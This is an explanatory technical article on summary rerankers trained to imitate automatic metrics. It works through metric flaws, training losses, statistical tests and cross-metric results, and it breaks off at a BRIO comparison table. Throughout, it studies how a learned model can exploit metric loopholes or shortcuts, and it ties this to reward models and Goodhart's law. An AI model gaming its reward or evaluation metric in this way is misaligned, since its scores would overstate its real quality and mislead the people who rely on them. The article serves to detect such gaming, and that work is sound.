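# Does a summary reranker learn what its metric is meant to measure, or exploit the metric's flaws?

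## What a summary reranker does and what it could be learning

A summary reranker is a model that scores several machine-written summaries of one document and selects the one with the best score. A separate model, the generator, writes these candidate summaries. Developers often train the reranker to put the candidates in the same order as an automatic metric, a program that gives a summary a numerical score. The metric substitutes for a careful reader's judgment of whether the summary is accurate and covers what matters, which is slower and more expensive to obtain. No metric matches that judgment exactly, so a reranker that raises its metric's score may have learned to recognise either good summaries or summaries that the metric overrates.

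### How a generator produces candidates

Generators such as BART and PEGASUS, two pretrained language models common in summarisation research around 2020, write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, as current large language models do. At each step the generator gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the document $x$ and on the tokens already written. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole summary $y$:

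$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p\big(y^{(i)} \mid x, y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(i-1)}\big)$$

There are too many possible summaries to check them all, so the generator searches approximately. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search repeatedly extends $k$ unfinished summaries and keeps the $k$ most probable extensions, ending with $k$ finished candidates. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different summaries. Candidates from one beam search tend to resemble each other closely, so a variant called diverse beam search penalizes repetition between them.

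Without a reranker, a system that uses beam search outputs the most probable summary it found. *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (Pernes, Mendes and Martins, 2022) explains why this may not be the best one. The generator's probabilities are only approximate, and they retain background knowledge from pretraining on other text, so a highly probable summary can contain information that the document lacks. Researchers call this hallucination. The training data are also noisy because they often come from web scraping with little checking.

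An example from Pernes and colleagues, an article about the boxer Kell Brook, shows how noise in the training data can affect a summary. BART's ordinary beam search produced a summary that ended "Click here for more boxing news." That line probably comes from the training data, CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. *SummEval*, by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, reprints one of those summaries, which ends with an invitation to click for Manchester United news. Expert raters gave it 2.0 out of 5 for consistency with its article. Reranking plainly helped with the boxing article, because the reranker chose, from eight candidates, a summary that ended with a fact about Brook's plans instead.

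### The metrics and what each one misses

A reference-based metric needs a reference, the human-written summary that comes with a document, while a reference-free metric needs only the document and the candidate. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) gives the expense of writing references as a main reason for the growth of reference-free metrics. A system in use has no reference for a new document, so it cannot compute a reference-based metric, and a reranker trained on that metric has to predict the score from the document and the candidate. A reference-free metric could rerank the candidates itself, so training a reranker on it only makes sense if the metric is slow or the developer wants to combine it with another one.

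The oldest metric still in wide use is ROUGE. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined it as a set of counts of the units that a machine summary shares with human-written ones: single words in ROUGE-1, pairs of adjacent words in ROUGE-2, the longest common subsequence of words in ROUGE-L. Its intent is to measure how much of the content that a human thought worth including has made it into the summary. The weakness is that shared words are not shared meaning, and a pair of sentences is enough to see it. Suppose a fire has injured two firefighters and nobody else, and the reference is:

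- *Two firefighters suffered burns in the library fire on Monday.*

A false candidate and a true one compete for the best score:

- False: *Two visitors suffered burns in the library fire on Monday.*
- True: *A blaze at the library on Monday injured two firefighters.*

ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. The usual score is F1, their harmonic mean. The reference and both candidates have ten words each. The false candidate shares nine words with the reference (all but "visitors"), so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The true candidate shares six ("the", "library", "on", "Monday", "two", "firefighters") and scores 0.6. A reranker that followed ROUGE-1 perfectly would therefore choose the false candidate.

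The example does not show how often this matters in practice. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human judgements on 25 summarisers for CNN/DailyMail and found that ROUGE-2 tracked them better than newer metrics did, although the newer ones had done better on older datasets. But their annotators checked which facts from the reference appeared in the summary. This measures coverage, as ROUGE is meant to, and an invented extra fact would not lower the score. Reranking is also harder than comparing whole systems, because a reranker must order individual summaries of the same document. Fabbri and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between ROUGE-1 and expert ratings of consistency, using eleven references per article and averaging scores over each system. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, report a correlation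 of 0.11 on the same ratings for individual summaries with a single reference. The two coefficients are of different kinds, so the size of the drop means little, but 0.11 is close to no correlation.

BERTScore does not require identical words. It represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities into a precision, a recall and an F1. It is meant to measure whether the candidate and reference mean the same thing. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which word-matching metrics rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". But BERTScore does not use the source document, which limits how well it can measure accuracy. Scialom and colleagues collect figures for 239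 BART summaries from XSum, a news dataset whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily. BERTScore's correlation with human judgements of correctness was 0.025, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1.

QuestEval, their own metric, needs no reference summary. To measure precision, one model generates questions from the summary and another answers them from the document; precision is high if those answers match the ones in the summary. To measure recall, the metric generates questions from the document, weights them by estimated importance, and measures how answerable they are from the summary. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Precision is intended to capture factual consistency and recall to capture relevance, and they report correlations with expert ratings of 0.42 and 0.39 respectively on individual CNN/DailyMail summaries. They also acknowledge that recall counts a question as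 answered even if the summary answers it wrongly. In their example, a summary that moves the Changing of the Guard from Buckingham Palace to St James's Palace still gets credit for answering where it took place, so only precision can penalise the error.

The CTC scores, named after the paper that introduced them, rest on a simpler quantity. Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, train a model that gives each token of one text a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that a second text supports that token. Write $\text{align}(a \to b)$ for the list of these numbers for text $a$ against text $b$. For a document $x$, a reference $r$ and a candidate $\hat{y}$, the two scores in the form that Pernes and colleagues use are

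$$\text{consistency} = \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(\hat{y} \to x)\big)$$

$$\text{relevance} = \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(\hat{y} \to x)\big) \times \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(r \to \hat{y})\big)$$

Consistency is reference-free and is meant to measure whether everything in the summary comes from the document. Relevance is also meant to measure whether the summary covers what the reference covers, so flaws in the reference affect the score. Both formulas are also weakened by averaging over tokens. In a 25-token summary, one wholly unsupported token lowers the mean by at most 0.04, even if it reverses the meaning. One XSum article reports that a soldier rescued from an avalanche is in a coma. The reranker of Pernes and colleagues selected a summary that said the army had declared him dead. CTC consistency gave that summary 85.7 out of 100, and gave 81.5 to a rival system's summary that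 correctly said he was in a coma.

FactCC is a classifier that checks each summary sentence against the whole document and needs no reference summary. To build it, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, took sentences from news articles, corrupted some by rule (swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding a "not"), and paraphrased others by machine translation into another language and back. They then trained the language model BERT on about a million such examples to tell consistent sentences from inconsistent ones. Its accuracy on 503 hand-labelled sentences was 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier does not learn to detect errors well if the rules cannot produce them. Most of its mistakes involved errors of common sense, and it cannot catch contradictions between two sentences of the same summary.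 *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that it fails on highly abstractive summaries, which rephrase the source most freely.

The newest option is to prompt a large language model with the document, the summary and a description of the quality to be judged, and use its verdict as the score. The prompt can state the intent directly, which no earlier metric allowed. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave several models the instructions that human annotators had received and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article. The best correlation with the human answers was 0.50, while an older model fine-tuned on the same kind of data reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the summaries, compared with 73% agreement among the human raters, and Gehrmann concludes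 that the two models rely on similar features. The ranking may not last, since the judges date from 2025 and the fine-tuned model had the advantage of in-domain training. The agreement between models is a more lasting concern, because a second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that reference-free metrics have a further problem: they are equivalent to generation models, which lets a system optimise them directly as it generates text and biases them towards the output of models similar to them.

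### Three things a reranker could have learned

Pernes and colleagues trained separate rerankers on ROUGE-L, QuestEval, CTC relevance, and the sum of the two CTC scores. Each reranker took a document and a candidate summary and returned a single number. Training for one metric usually raised the others as well. On CNN/DailyMail, for example, the reranker trained on QuestEval raised the FactCC score from 55.7 to 59.2. They took this as a possible sign that the model had learned a useful measure of quality "rather than exploiting possible loopholes" of the metrics. A loophole here is a feature that raises a metric's score without raising the quality the metric is meant to measure.

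The inference is reasonable, and the authors state it cautiously, but metrics can also rise together because they reward the same superficial feature, and copying is an obvious candidate. When Fabbri and colleagues compared systems on CNN/DailyMail, the average length of the fragments that a summary copies from its article had a correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of consistency. Of the measures they tried, only ROUGE-3 and the recall version of BERTScore had a higher correlation. A reranker that had learned only to select the candidate with the longest copied passages could therefore score well on several metrics at once, and its choice would be right for many documents.

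In a separate experiment, Pernes and colleagues asked whether their model had learned to approximate its metric in general or had learned only features specific to the generator that produced the candidates. Combined with the question about loopholes, this leaves three possibilities.

The reranker may have learned the intended quality. Because it is trained only on the metric's scores, this can happen only where it fails to reproduce the metric's errors, for instance because the errors are too irregular to predict while the part of the score that tracks quality is predictable. This is easier to imagine with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, because the reranker doesn't see the reference.

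The reranker may instead have learned to reproduce the metric accurately, including its flaws, because that is what training rewards. If those flaws are rare, it will be nearly as good as a reranker that has learned to judge quality itself.

The reranker may instead have learned shortcuts, features that predict the metric only among the candidates it was trained on. For example, if a generator tends to invent details in long summaries, its shorter candidates will usually get better consistency scores. A reranker can then do well in training by favouring short summaries, but rank candidates poorly when another generator makes its mistakes in short ones.

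A metric can score a summary with an error above one without, as in this example with an invented document: *Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in June because repairs would cost £2 million. The pool opened in 1962.* Suppose the target metric is a simplified CTC consistency score, which averages the scores of a summary's words. A word scores 1 if the document supports it directly, 0.5 if it is a fair rewording, and 0 if it has no support. Candidate A has four reworded words out of fourteen ("will", "shut", "its", "bill") and scores 12/14. Candidate B copies eighteen words correctly and gets one wrong, so it scores 18/19. Candidate C has one false word out of four and scores 3/4.

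| Candidate | Accurate? | Metric score | Reranker that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harwick's swimming pool will shut in June because of its £2 million repair bill. | Yes | 0.86 | One that has learned the intended quality |
| B. Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in July because repairs would cost £2 million. | No, wrong month | 0.95 | One that has learned the metric, flaws included |
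| C. Council saves town's pool. | No, the opposite happened | 0.75 | One that has learned the shortcut "shorter is better" |

If candidate B had the right month, it would be accurate and score 1.00, so selecting it would not show whether the reranker had learned quality or copied the metric. Only documents on which the metric errs can distinguish the two, and an average over a whole test set can hide those cases.

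A real reranker probably learns several things at once. It may have learned to spot wrong names, picked up its metric's bias toward long copied passages, and come to prefer a certain length because of its training candidates, and the influence of each may vary by document. The metrics may also respond partly to factuality and partly to surface features. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human factuality labels from surface features such as word overlap, then grouped summaries by how well the classifier did on them. Every metric tested, including those that prompt a language model, performed best on the summaries the classifier got right, and even specialised metrics struggled on the hard ones. A reranker that relies on surface features may therefore be copying its metric accurately.

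The question also applies to models newer than those of 2022. Gehrmann points out that reward models, which score the outputs of large language models during training, do the same job as metrics, and that both are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A developer who samples several summaries from a current model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest is running a reranker, and needs to distinguish the same three possibilities. The tests below are in a sensible order to run them.

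| Test | What the tester does | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the target metric | Compares the reranker's order with the metric's on new documents from the same generator | Successful training from failed training, but not the three possibilities from one another |
| Cross-metric test | Scores the selected summaries with metrics other than the target | Loopholes peculiar to the target metric from qualities, or flaws, that several metrics share |
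| Cross-generator test | Applies the reranker to another generator's candidates | Shortcuts from the other two possibilities |
| Feature test | Changes one feature of a summary, such as its length, and records the change in score | Intended quality from a loophole or shortcut, for that feature only |
| More candidates | Enlarges the set of candidates step by step | Intended quality from loopholes, if the metric keeps rising after quality has stopped |
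| Human judgement | Asks readers to compare the selected summaries with the alternatives | Intended quality from both loopholes and shortcuts, but not loopholes from shortcuts |

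## How the reranker is trained and how closely it follows its metric

Training a reranker requires documents with human-written summaries, a generator and a target metric. Pernes and colleagues call their model an energy-based reranker because it gives each candidate an energy, a number that should be low for a good summary and high for a bad one. They built it for CNN/DailyMail and XSum in four steps:

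1. BART, already fine-tuned on the dataset, writes eight candidates for each document by diverse beam search.
2. The target metric scores each candidate, using the reference if it needs one.
3. The scores put the eight candidates in order, from best to worst.
4. BERT-base, a fairly small language model, takes the document and one candidate as input and returns that candidate's energy. Training adjusts the model so that the energies rise from the metric's best candidate to its worst.

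Only step 2 uses the reference. After training, the system outputs the candidate with the lowest energy. The reranker scored 1,000 pairs of documents and summaries in 23 seconds, while QuestEval took 115 times as long, or about 44 minutes.

### The loss function and its alternatives

The training loss, ListMLE, turns the energies into a probability for the whole ordering. Let $E_i$ be the energy of the candidate that the metric ranks $i$-th out of $k$, and let $\tau$ be a temperature, which Pernes and colleagues set to 1. The probability of the metric's order is

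$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(-E_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} \exp(-E_j/\tau)}$$

and the loss is $-\log P$, averaged over documents. Each factor is the probability that candidate $i$ comes first among the candidates not yet placed.

Suppose the metric ranks three candidates from best to worst, and their energies are −1, 0 and 1. The probability that the best one comes first is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{-1}) = 2.718/4.086 = 0.665$. The probability that the middle one then comes before the worst is $1/(1+0.368) = 0.731$. Only the worst candidate is left after that, so its factor is 1. The probability of the full order is the product, 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. If the energies were reversed, the probability would be 0.02 and the loss 3.72.

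Adding the same number to all the energies for one document leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not make energies comparable between documents. Pernes and colleagues observed that their reranker gave XSum summaries higher energies than CNN/DailyMail summaries and took this as lower confidence, but nothing in the loss supports that reading. The loss also depends only on the order of the metric's scores, not on the gaps between them. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.40 produce the same training signal as 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, even though the difference between 0.90 and 0.89 may be noise. Mistakes at the bottom of the list also raise the loss, although they have no effect on the output. In the example, swapping the energies of the top two candidates raises the loss to 1.53, and swapping those of the bottom two raises it to 1.72.

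Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, compared candidates two at a time instead. Their model scores a candidate by the similarity between its vector and the document's, so a high score is good. Write $h_i$ for the score of the candidate that ROUGE ranks $i$-th. For every pair with $i$ ranked above $j$, the loss adds

$$\max\big(0,\; h_j - h_i + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best candidate must score at least 0.01 above the second and 0.02 above the third to avoid a penalty. Another term penalises the model whenever a candidate scores higher than the reference. The model therefore scores references during training and can learn how they typically read, including any leftover web-page text.

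Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, trained a classifier to label the candidate with the highest metric score as positive and the others as negative. They did not give each candidate its own class because many candidates tie on the metric. They found that training on only the best and worst of each document's 60 candidates worked well.

The choice between such losses may not matter much. Pernes and colleagues replaced ListMLE with a margin loss from machine translation, which penalizes energy gaps smaller than the gap in the metric. The reranker trained on QuestEval then scored 44.22 on CNN/DailyMail instead of 44.27, and most of the differences between the two losses were not statistically significant. The basic method is still in use. In *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained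 a reranker to pick the candidate headline that shares the most words with the reference. The reranker raised ROUGE-1 from 35.63 to 36.34 for headlines a fifth as long as their source text.

Where the training candidates come from probably matters more. A generator behaves differently on documents it was trained on, because its training included their references. Ravaut and colleagues therefore split the training set in two, fine-tuned a generator on each half, and used each generator to produce candidates only for the other half. Pernes and colleagues used public versions of BART and mention no such split, so some of their training candidates may have been unusually close to the references. An, Zhong and colleagues (2022) note in *CoLo* that changing the generator or its decoding method also requires preparing the training candidates again and retraining the reranker.

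### What a reranker can learn without the reference

The reference is only one of many acceptable summaries of a document. Another writer would have chosen different words and perhaps different facts, so a reference-based metric would have given the same candidate a different score. The reranker scores candidates without access to the reference.

Suppose that training minimised the squared error between the reranker's prediction $s$ and the metric's score $\phi$. For a given document $x$ and candidate $\hat{y}$, let $\bar\phi$ be the average score over all the references $Y$ that people might have written. The expected error then has two parts:

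$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - \phi(x, Y, \hat{y}))^2\big] = (s - \bar\phi)^2 + \text{Var}(\phi)$$

The variance does not depend on $s$, so the best possible prediction is the average, $\bar\phi$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the scores but is not an input to the model. They studied models trained on human preferences, where the hidden context might be who gave the rating, but an unseen reference also fits their definition.

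However, rerankers usually train on orderings, which changes the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard loss for pairwise comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. With two candidates, ListMLE is the same loss. With eight, the exact ranking rule differs, but the training data still show only which candidate did better, not by how much. A yes-or-no classifier like SummaReranker estimates the probability that a candidate is the best of its group.

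The average score and the probability of winning can favour different candidates. Take the two candidates from the library fire example, the false one about visitors and the true one about firefighters. Suppose 55% of writers would produce the reference used there, in which two firefighters "suffered burns". The other 45% would write "A library blaze injured two firefighters on Monday, officials said." The ROUGE-1 scores are:

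| Candidate | "Suffered burns" reference (55%) | "Blaze" reference (45%) | Average score | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (visitors) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 55% |
| True (firefighters) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.690 | 45% |

A reranker trained by squared error would narrowly favor the true candidate. One trained with ListMLE would choose the false candidate, because it scores higher more often and ListMLE ignores how far behind it falls when it scores lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orderings agree if the hidden information disturbs every option's score independently and in the same way. That condition fails here, since a change of reference moves the false candidate's score by 0.5 and the true one's by 0.2. They also prove that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover the order of the average scores.

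Averaging can therefore remove errors that depend on the wording of one reference, and it greatly reduces the influence of an odd detail that only one writer would include. With only the "suffered burns" reference, the false candidate scores 0.3 higher on ROUGE-1, but its average across references is lower. This correction depends on how much writers vary. If more than 57% of them used the "suffered burns" wording, the false candidate would have the higher average too.

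Averaging does not remove flaws that recur with most references. ROUGE gives almost full credit to a candidate with one wrong word, whoever wrote the reference. If most writers for a news site copy sentences from the article, a candidate that copies them will score well on average. An invitation to click for more boxing news adds little to the average score if few references contain one, but a reranker will learn to favour it if references for boxing articles usually do. XSum's references are known to contain many claims that their articles do not support, and a reranker can learn to favour the predictable ones.

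Averaging over references affects only the coverage factor of CTC relevance. The consistency factor is unchanged, so it still penalises a single false word in a long summary only lightly. QuestEval and CTC consistency involve no such averaging because they don't use references, so a sufficiently capable reranker could learn either metric exactly, including its errors. It would miss an error only if it lacked the capacity or training data to learn it.

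### The connection with minimum Bayes risk decoding

The average over possible references is also the target of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method used mostly in machine translation. It selects the candidate with the highest expected score over the references that people might write. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice the method uses other outputs of the generator as substitute references and averages the candidate's scores against them:

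$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_{\hat{y}} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(\hat{y}, y^{(m)}), \qquad y^{(m)} \sim p(y \mid x)$$

*Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) states that this method assumes the generator reliably approximates human translators. The method also takes a lot of compute. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) points out that it needs one metric evaluation for every pair of candidate and substitute reference, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of candidates if the same outputs serve as both.

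An ideal reranker trained with squared error would estimate the same average, but from references that people wrote for the training documents. The two methods should therefore fail differently. If most of a generator's outputs contain the same invented fact, they will raise each other's scores under minimum Bayes risk decoding. The reranker avoids that problem but learns the conventions of its training references.

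This connection follows from the definitions, but the translation literature mostly treats the methods as separate. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares minimum Bayes risk decoding with a reranker that combines several reference-free scores, with weights tuned to maximise a reference-based metric. However, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that several later generation methods are special cases of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Results can differ a lot in practice. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) reports that human raters preferred both minimum Bayes risk output and ordinary beam search to translations chosen by a reference-free metric, some of which were unrelated to the source sentence. Poor candidates may have been partly responsible, but we cannot assume that a reference-free selector approximates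 the average well.

### How much of the available gain the reranker captures

A developer needs to check that a reranker follows its metric before asking why it does. The check uses new documents and candidates from the same generator. It compares the average metric score of the reranker's choices with the averages for three alternatives: a random candidate; the generator's first choice, which the system would output without a reranker; and the candidate with the highest true metric score, which a perfect reranker would choose.

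The share of the available gain puts the result on a common scale:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{reranker} - \text{first choice}}{\text{perfect} - \text{first choice}}$$

On CNN/DailyMail, BART's first choice had an average QuestEval score of 43.28, the reranker trained on QuestEval reached 44.27, and perfect selection would have reached 45.74. The reranker gained 0.99 points out of a possible 2.46, or 40%. Similar calculations are possible for XSum and for the ROUGE-1 scores in SimCLS:

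| Reranker and metric | Dataset | First choice | Reranker | Perfect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pernes and colleagues, QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail | 43.28 | 44.27 | 45.74 | 40% |
| Pernes and colleagues, QuestEval | XSum | 28.27 | 29.89 | 32.28 | 40% |
| Liu and Liu, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail | 44.39 | 46.67 | 54.36 | 23% |
| Liu and Liu, ROUGE-1 | XSum | 47.10 | 47.61 | 52.45 | 10% |

A reranker can beat a random choice of candidate and still be useless, because the system's first choice may be better. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, measured both baselines for 20 CNN/DailyMail candidates from a version of PEGASUS without summarisation training. With diverse beam search, the first choice had a ROUGE-1 of 34.35 and a random choice 31.73. A reranker that scored 33 would have learned something, but the system would do better without it. With sampling,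 the first candidate scored about the same as a random one (32.14 and 32.12), as expected when the order of the draws carries no information. A random choice is therefore also the right baseline for a developer who samples several summaries from a current language model.

Shares are comparable only when the candidates are the same, because a more varied set raises the best possible score more than it raises the reranker's. On a validation set, Pernes and colleagues increased the diversity of BART's candidates from none to the level they had used in training. The ROUGE-L of perfect selection rose from 46.95 to 50.72, while their reranker's rose only from 43.50 to 44.92. They used ordinary beam search for the final tests because diversity lowered most of the scores. Counting how often the reranker picks the candidate with the highest metric score is a poor substitute for the share, because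 candidates from one beam search often tie or nearly tie, and picking the wrong one then lowers the score little or not at all.

The lower shares for ROUGE fit the argument about hidden references, although the two studies also differ in their models and numbers of candidates. A perfect reranker for ROUGE uses the reference, and some of its gain is luck. Suppose a document's candidates are equally good on average, but their scores against the particular reference vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of eight will then score about 7 points above the average, and the best of sixteen about 9. No reranker could capture any of that gain without the reference. Consistent with this, Pernes and colleagues found that the gap between their rerankers and perfect selection tended to widen as they added candidates, most of all for ROUGE-L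 and CTC relevance, the two metrics that use a reference.

This also affects what we can infer about the generator from a large gap. For SummaReranker, Ravaut and colleagues calculated that always selecting the best of 60 candidates, instead of PEGASUS's first choice, would raise ROUGE-1 from 44.23 to 57.70. They concluded that summarisers were not being used to their full capacity. That is probably true to some extent, but part of the 13-point gain comes from chance agreement with one person's wording. Documents with several references, such as those Fabbri and colleagues used, allow a fairer estimate. A tester can pick the best candidate using one reference and score it against the others, so a lucky match with the first doesn't count.

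Luck of this kind cannot explain why the QuestEval reranker missed 60% of its available gain, because QuestEval uses no reference. More likely, BERT-base was too limited to reproduce the metric's question generation and answering. It accepts at most 512 tokens, and CNN/DailyMail articles average about 770 words, so its input probably left out the end of many articles. CTC consistency, which a single model computes much faster, seems to have been easier to imitate. The reranker trained on the sum of the two CTC scores captured 68% of the available gain in consistency on CNN/DailyMail and 64% on XSum, although consistency was only part of its target.

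A low share does not show that the reranker learned the quality behind the metric and avoided its flaws. A reranker that chooses at random would also have a low share, without exploiting flaws or recognising quality. A weak reranker may also have learned whichever part of the metric was easiest to predict, and that part could be a surface feature such as copying. If choosing candidates with longer copied passages accounted for one point of the 2.46 available on QuestEval, a reranker's entire 0.99-point gain could come from copying.

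Disagreeing with the metric would count in a reranker's favour only where the metric is wrong. Suppose readers check 100 pairs of candidate summaries and find that the metric scores the better one higher in 80. If a reranker disagrees with the metric on 30 pairs spread evenly over the hundred, it will get 24 wrong that the metric had right and fix only 6 of the metric's errors, so it will be right on 62. To equal the metric, it would need at least 15 of its 30 disagreements to fall among the metric's 20 errors.

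## Scoring the chosen summaries with other metrics

A reranker can raise its score on the target metric either by choosing better summaries or by exploiting the metric's flaws. The cross-metric test helps tell these apart by scoring the chosen summaries with metrics that were not used to train the reranker. Better summaries should also score higher on other metrics that measure the same quality, while summaries that exploit a flaw should not, unless the other metrics share that flaw. The test needs no human readers or new candidate summaries.

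### Building the table

The table has a row for each reranker, labelled with its target metric, and a column for each evaluation metric. The first row gives the scores of the generator's first choice. Subtracting that row from the others turns every other cell into a gain or a loss. Pernes and colleagues obtained these results on CNN/DailyMail, shown here as changes from BART's first choice:

| Target metric | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC |
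|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BART's scores) | 43.64 | 20.75 | 40.52 | 43.28 | 95.01 | 61.75 | 55.68 |
| ROUGE-L | +1.26 | +0.83 | +1.23 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −0.73 |
| QuestEval | +0.43 | +0.38 | +0.42 | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.73 | +3.55 |
| CTC relevance | +0.40 | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.92 | +1.65 | +4.60 |
| CTC consistency + relevance | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.51 | +1.14 | +1.57 | +5.99 |

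When the row and column name the same metric, a gain shows only that training worked. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) leaves such cells blank in its tables, so readers can't count them as evidence. Only the other cells help show whether a reranker exploits flaws in its metric. The sizes of gains can't be compared across columns because the metrics have different scales. CTC consistency can rise by at most 5 points, and FactCC by 44.

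### Testing the differences

Each change needs a measure of its uncertainty. Scores vary far more between documents than between two summaries of the same document, so the test should compare the summaries document by document. Suppose a metric's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across documents, while the difference between the reranker's choice and the generator's first choice has a standard deviation of 3. On 10,000 documents, the standard error of the average difference is $3/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.03$ points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would give $\sqrt{2} \times 10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.14$. A gain of 0.2 points is nearly seven standard errors by the paired calculation and less than one and a half by the unpaired one.

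Pernes and colleagues used a permutation test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If reranking made no difference, each document's two summaries would be just as likely to have each other's scores. The test therefore repeatedly gives each document's score difference a random sign and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. For example, if six documents had differences of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the total would be 11. Of the 64 ways to assign the signs, three give a total of 11 or more and three give −11 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or about 0.09. The average gain of 1.83 points would therefore not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

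Large tables also produce false positives. Comparing four rerankers with the baseline on seven metrics takes 28 tests, and on average 1.4 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if reranking changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0018. Soetedjo and colleagues applied this correction for their three baselines. They combined it with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly samples documents from the test set with replacement and recomputes the difference each time.

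In their main table, Pernes and colleagues mark whether the best system in each column differs significantly from the second best. They do not test each reranker against BART, so they report no significance tests for the gains and losses above. With a test set of about 11,000 articles, most of the larger differences are probably real. The loss of 0.73 on FactCC is harder to judge. If FactCC gives each summary a single yes-or-no verdict, the standard error depends on how many verdicts reranking changed. The loss would be significant at the 5% level if reranking changed 10% of the verdicts (a standard error of 0.30 points), but not if it changed 20% (0.43 points).

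### Reading the results

The reranker trained on CTC relevance raised relevance from 61.75 to 63.40 and FactCC from 55.68 to 60.28. This is fairly good evidence that it was not exploiting a flaw specific to the CTC scores. Both FactCC and one factor of the relevance score measure whether the document supports the summary, but CTC averages over single tokens, while FactCC classifies whole sentences. Exploiting a quirk of token averaging would not obviously improve FactCC.

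The many plus signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the seven columns are not all independent checks. Three are versions of ROUGE, and two are CTC scores that share a factor. FactCC and the reranker are also both built on BERT, so they may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. This cannot fully explain the gains, because the reranker trained on ROUGE-L is also built on BERT and its FactCC score fell.

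That reranker raised ROUGE-L from 40.52 to 41.75, while FactCC fell to 54.95 and CTC consistency did not change. SummaReranker, which was trained on ROUGE and two other metrics, had a similar result in the same tests, with ROUGE-L at 41.87 and FactCC at 54.50. A loss on another metric suggests a loophole only if both metrics are meant to measure the same quality. ROUGE is meant to measure coverage, and a reranker can choose summaries that have better coverage but are no more accurate, so these losses are not evidence of exploitation. CTC relevance, which does reward coverage, rose by 0.41.

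The XSum results are less informative. The reranker trained on CTC relevance gained 2.57 points on relevance and 2.31 on consistency, but its FactCC score was 26.28, the same as BART's. The reranker may have exploited a flaw in the CTC scores, but it is equally possible that FactCC cannot detect the improvement, since it is unreliable on summaries as abstractive as XSum's. The reranker trained on ROUGE-L gained 0.93 on FactCC on XSum but lost ground on CNN/DailyMail, so its result on one dataset does not carry over to the other.

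### BRIO and the problem of deciding which metric is wrong

BRIO is a generator whose developers fine-tuned it with an additional ranking loss. The loss trains the model to give higher probability to candidates with higher ROUGE scores. Pernes and colleagues included it in their tests on CNN/DailyMail, where its scores conflict far more than those of any reranker:

| System | ROUGE-L | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC |
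|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 40.52 | 43.28 | 95.01 | 61.75 | 55.68 |
| Reranker trained on ROUGE-L | 41.75 | 43.60 | 95.01 | 62.16 | 54.95 |
| BRIO | 44.86 | 43.49 | 89.61 | 60.75 | 33.05 |

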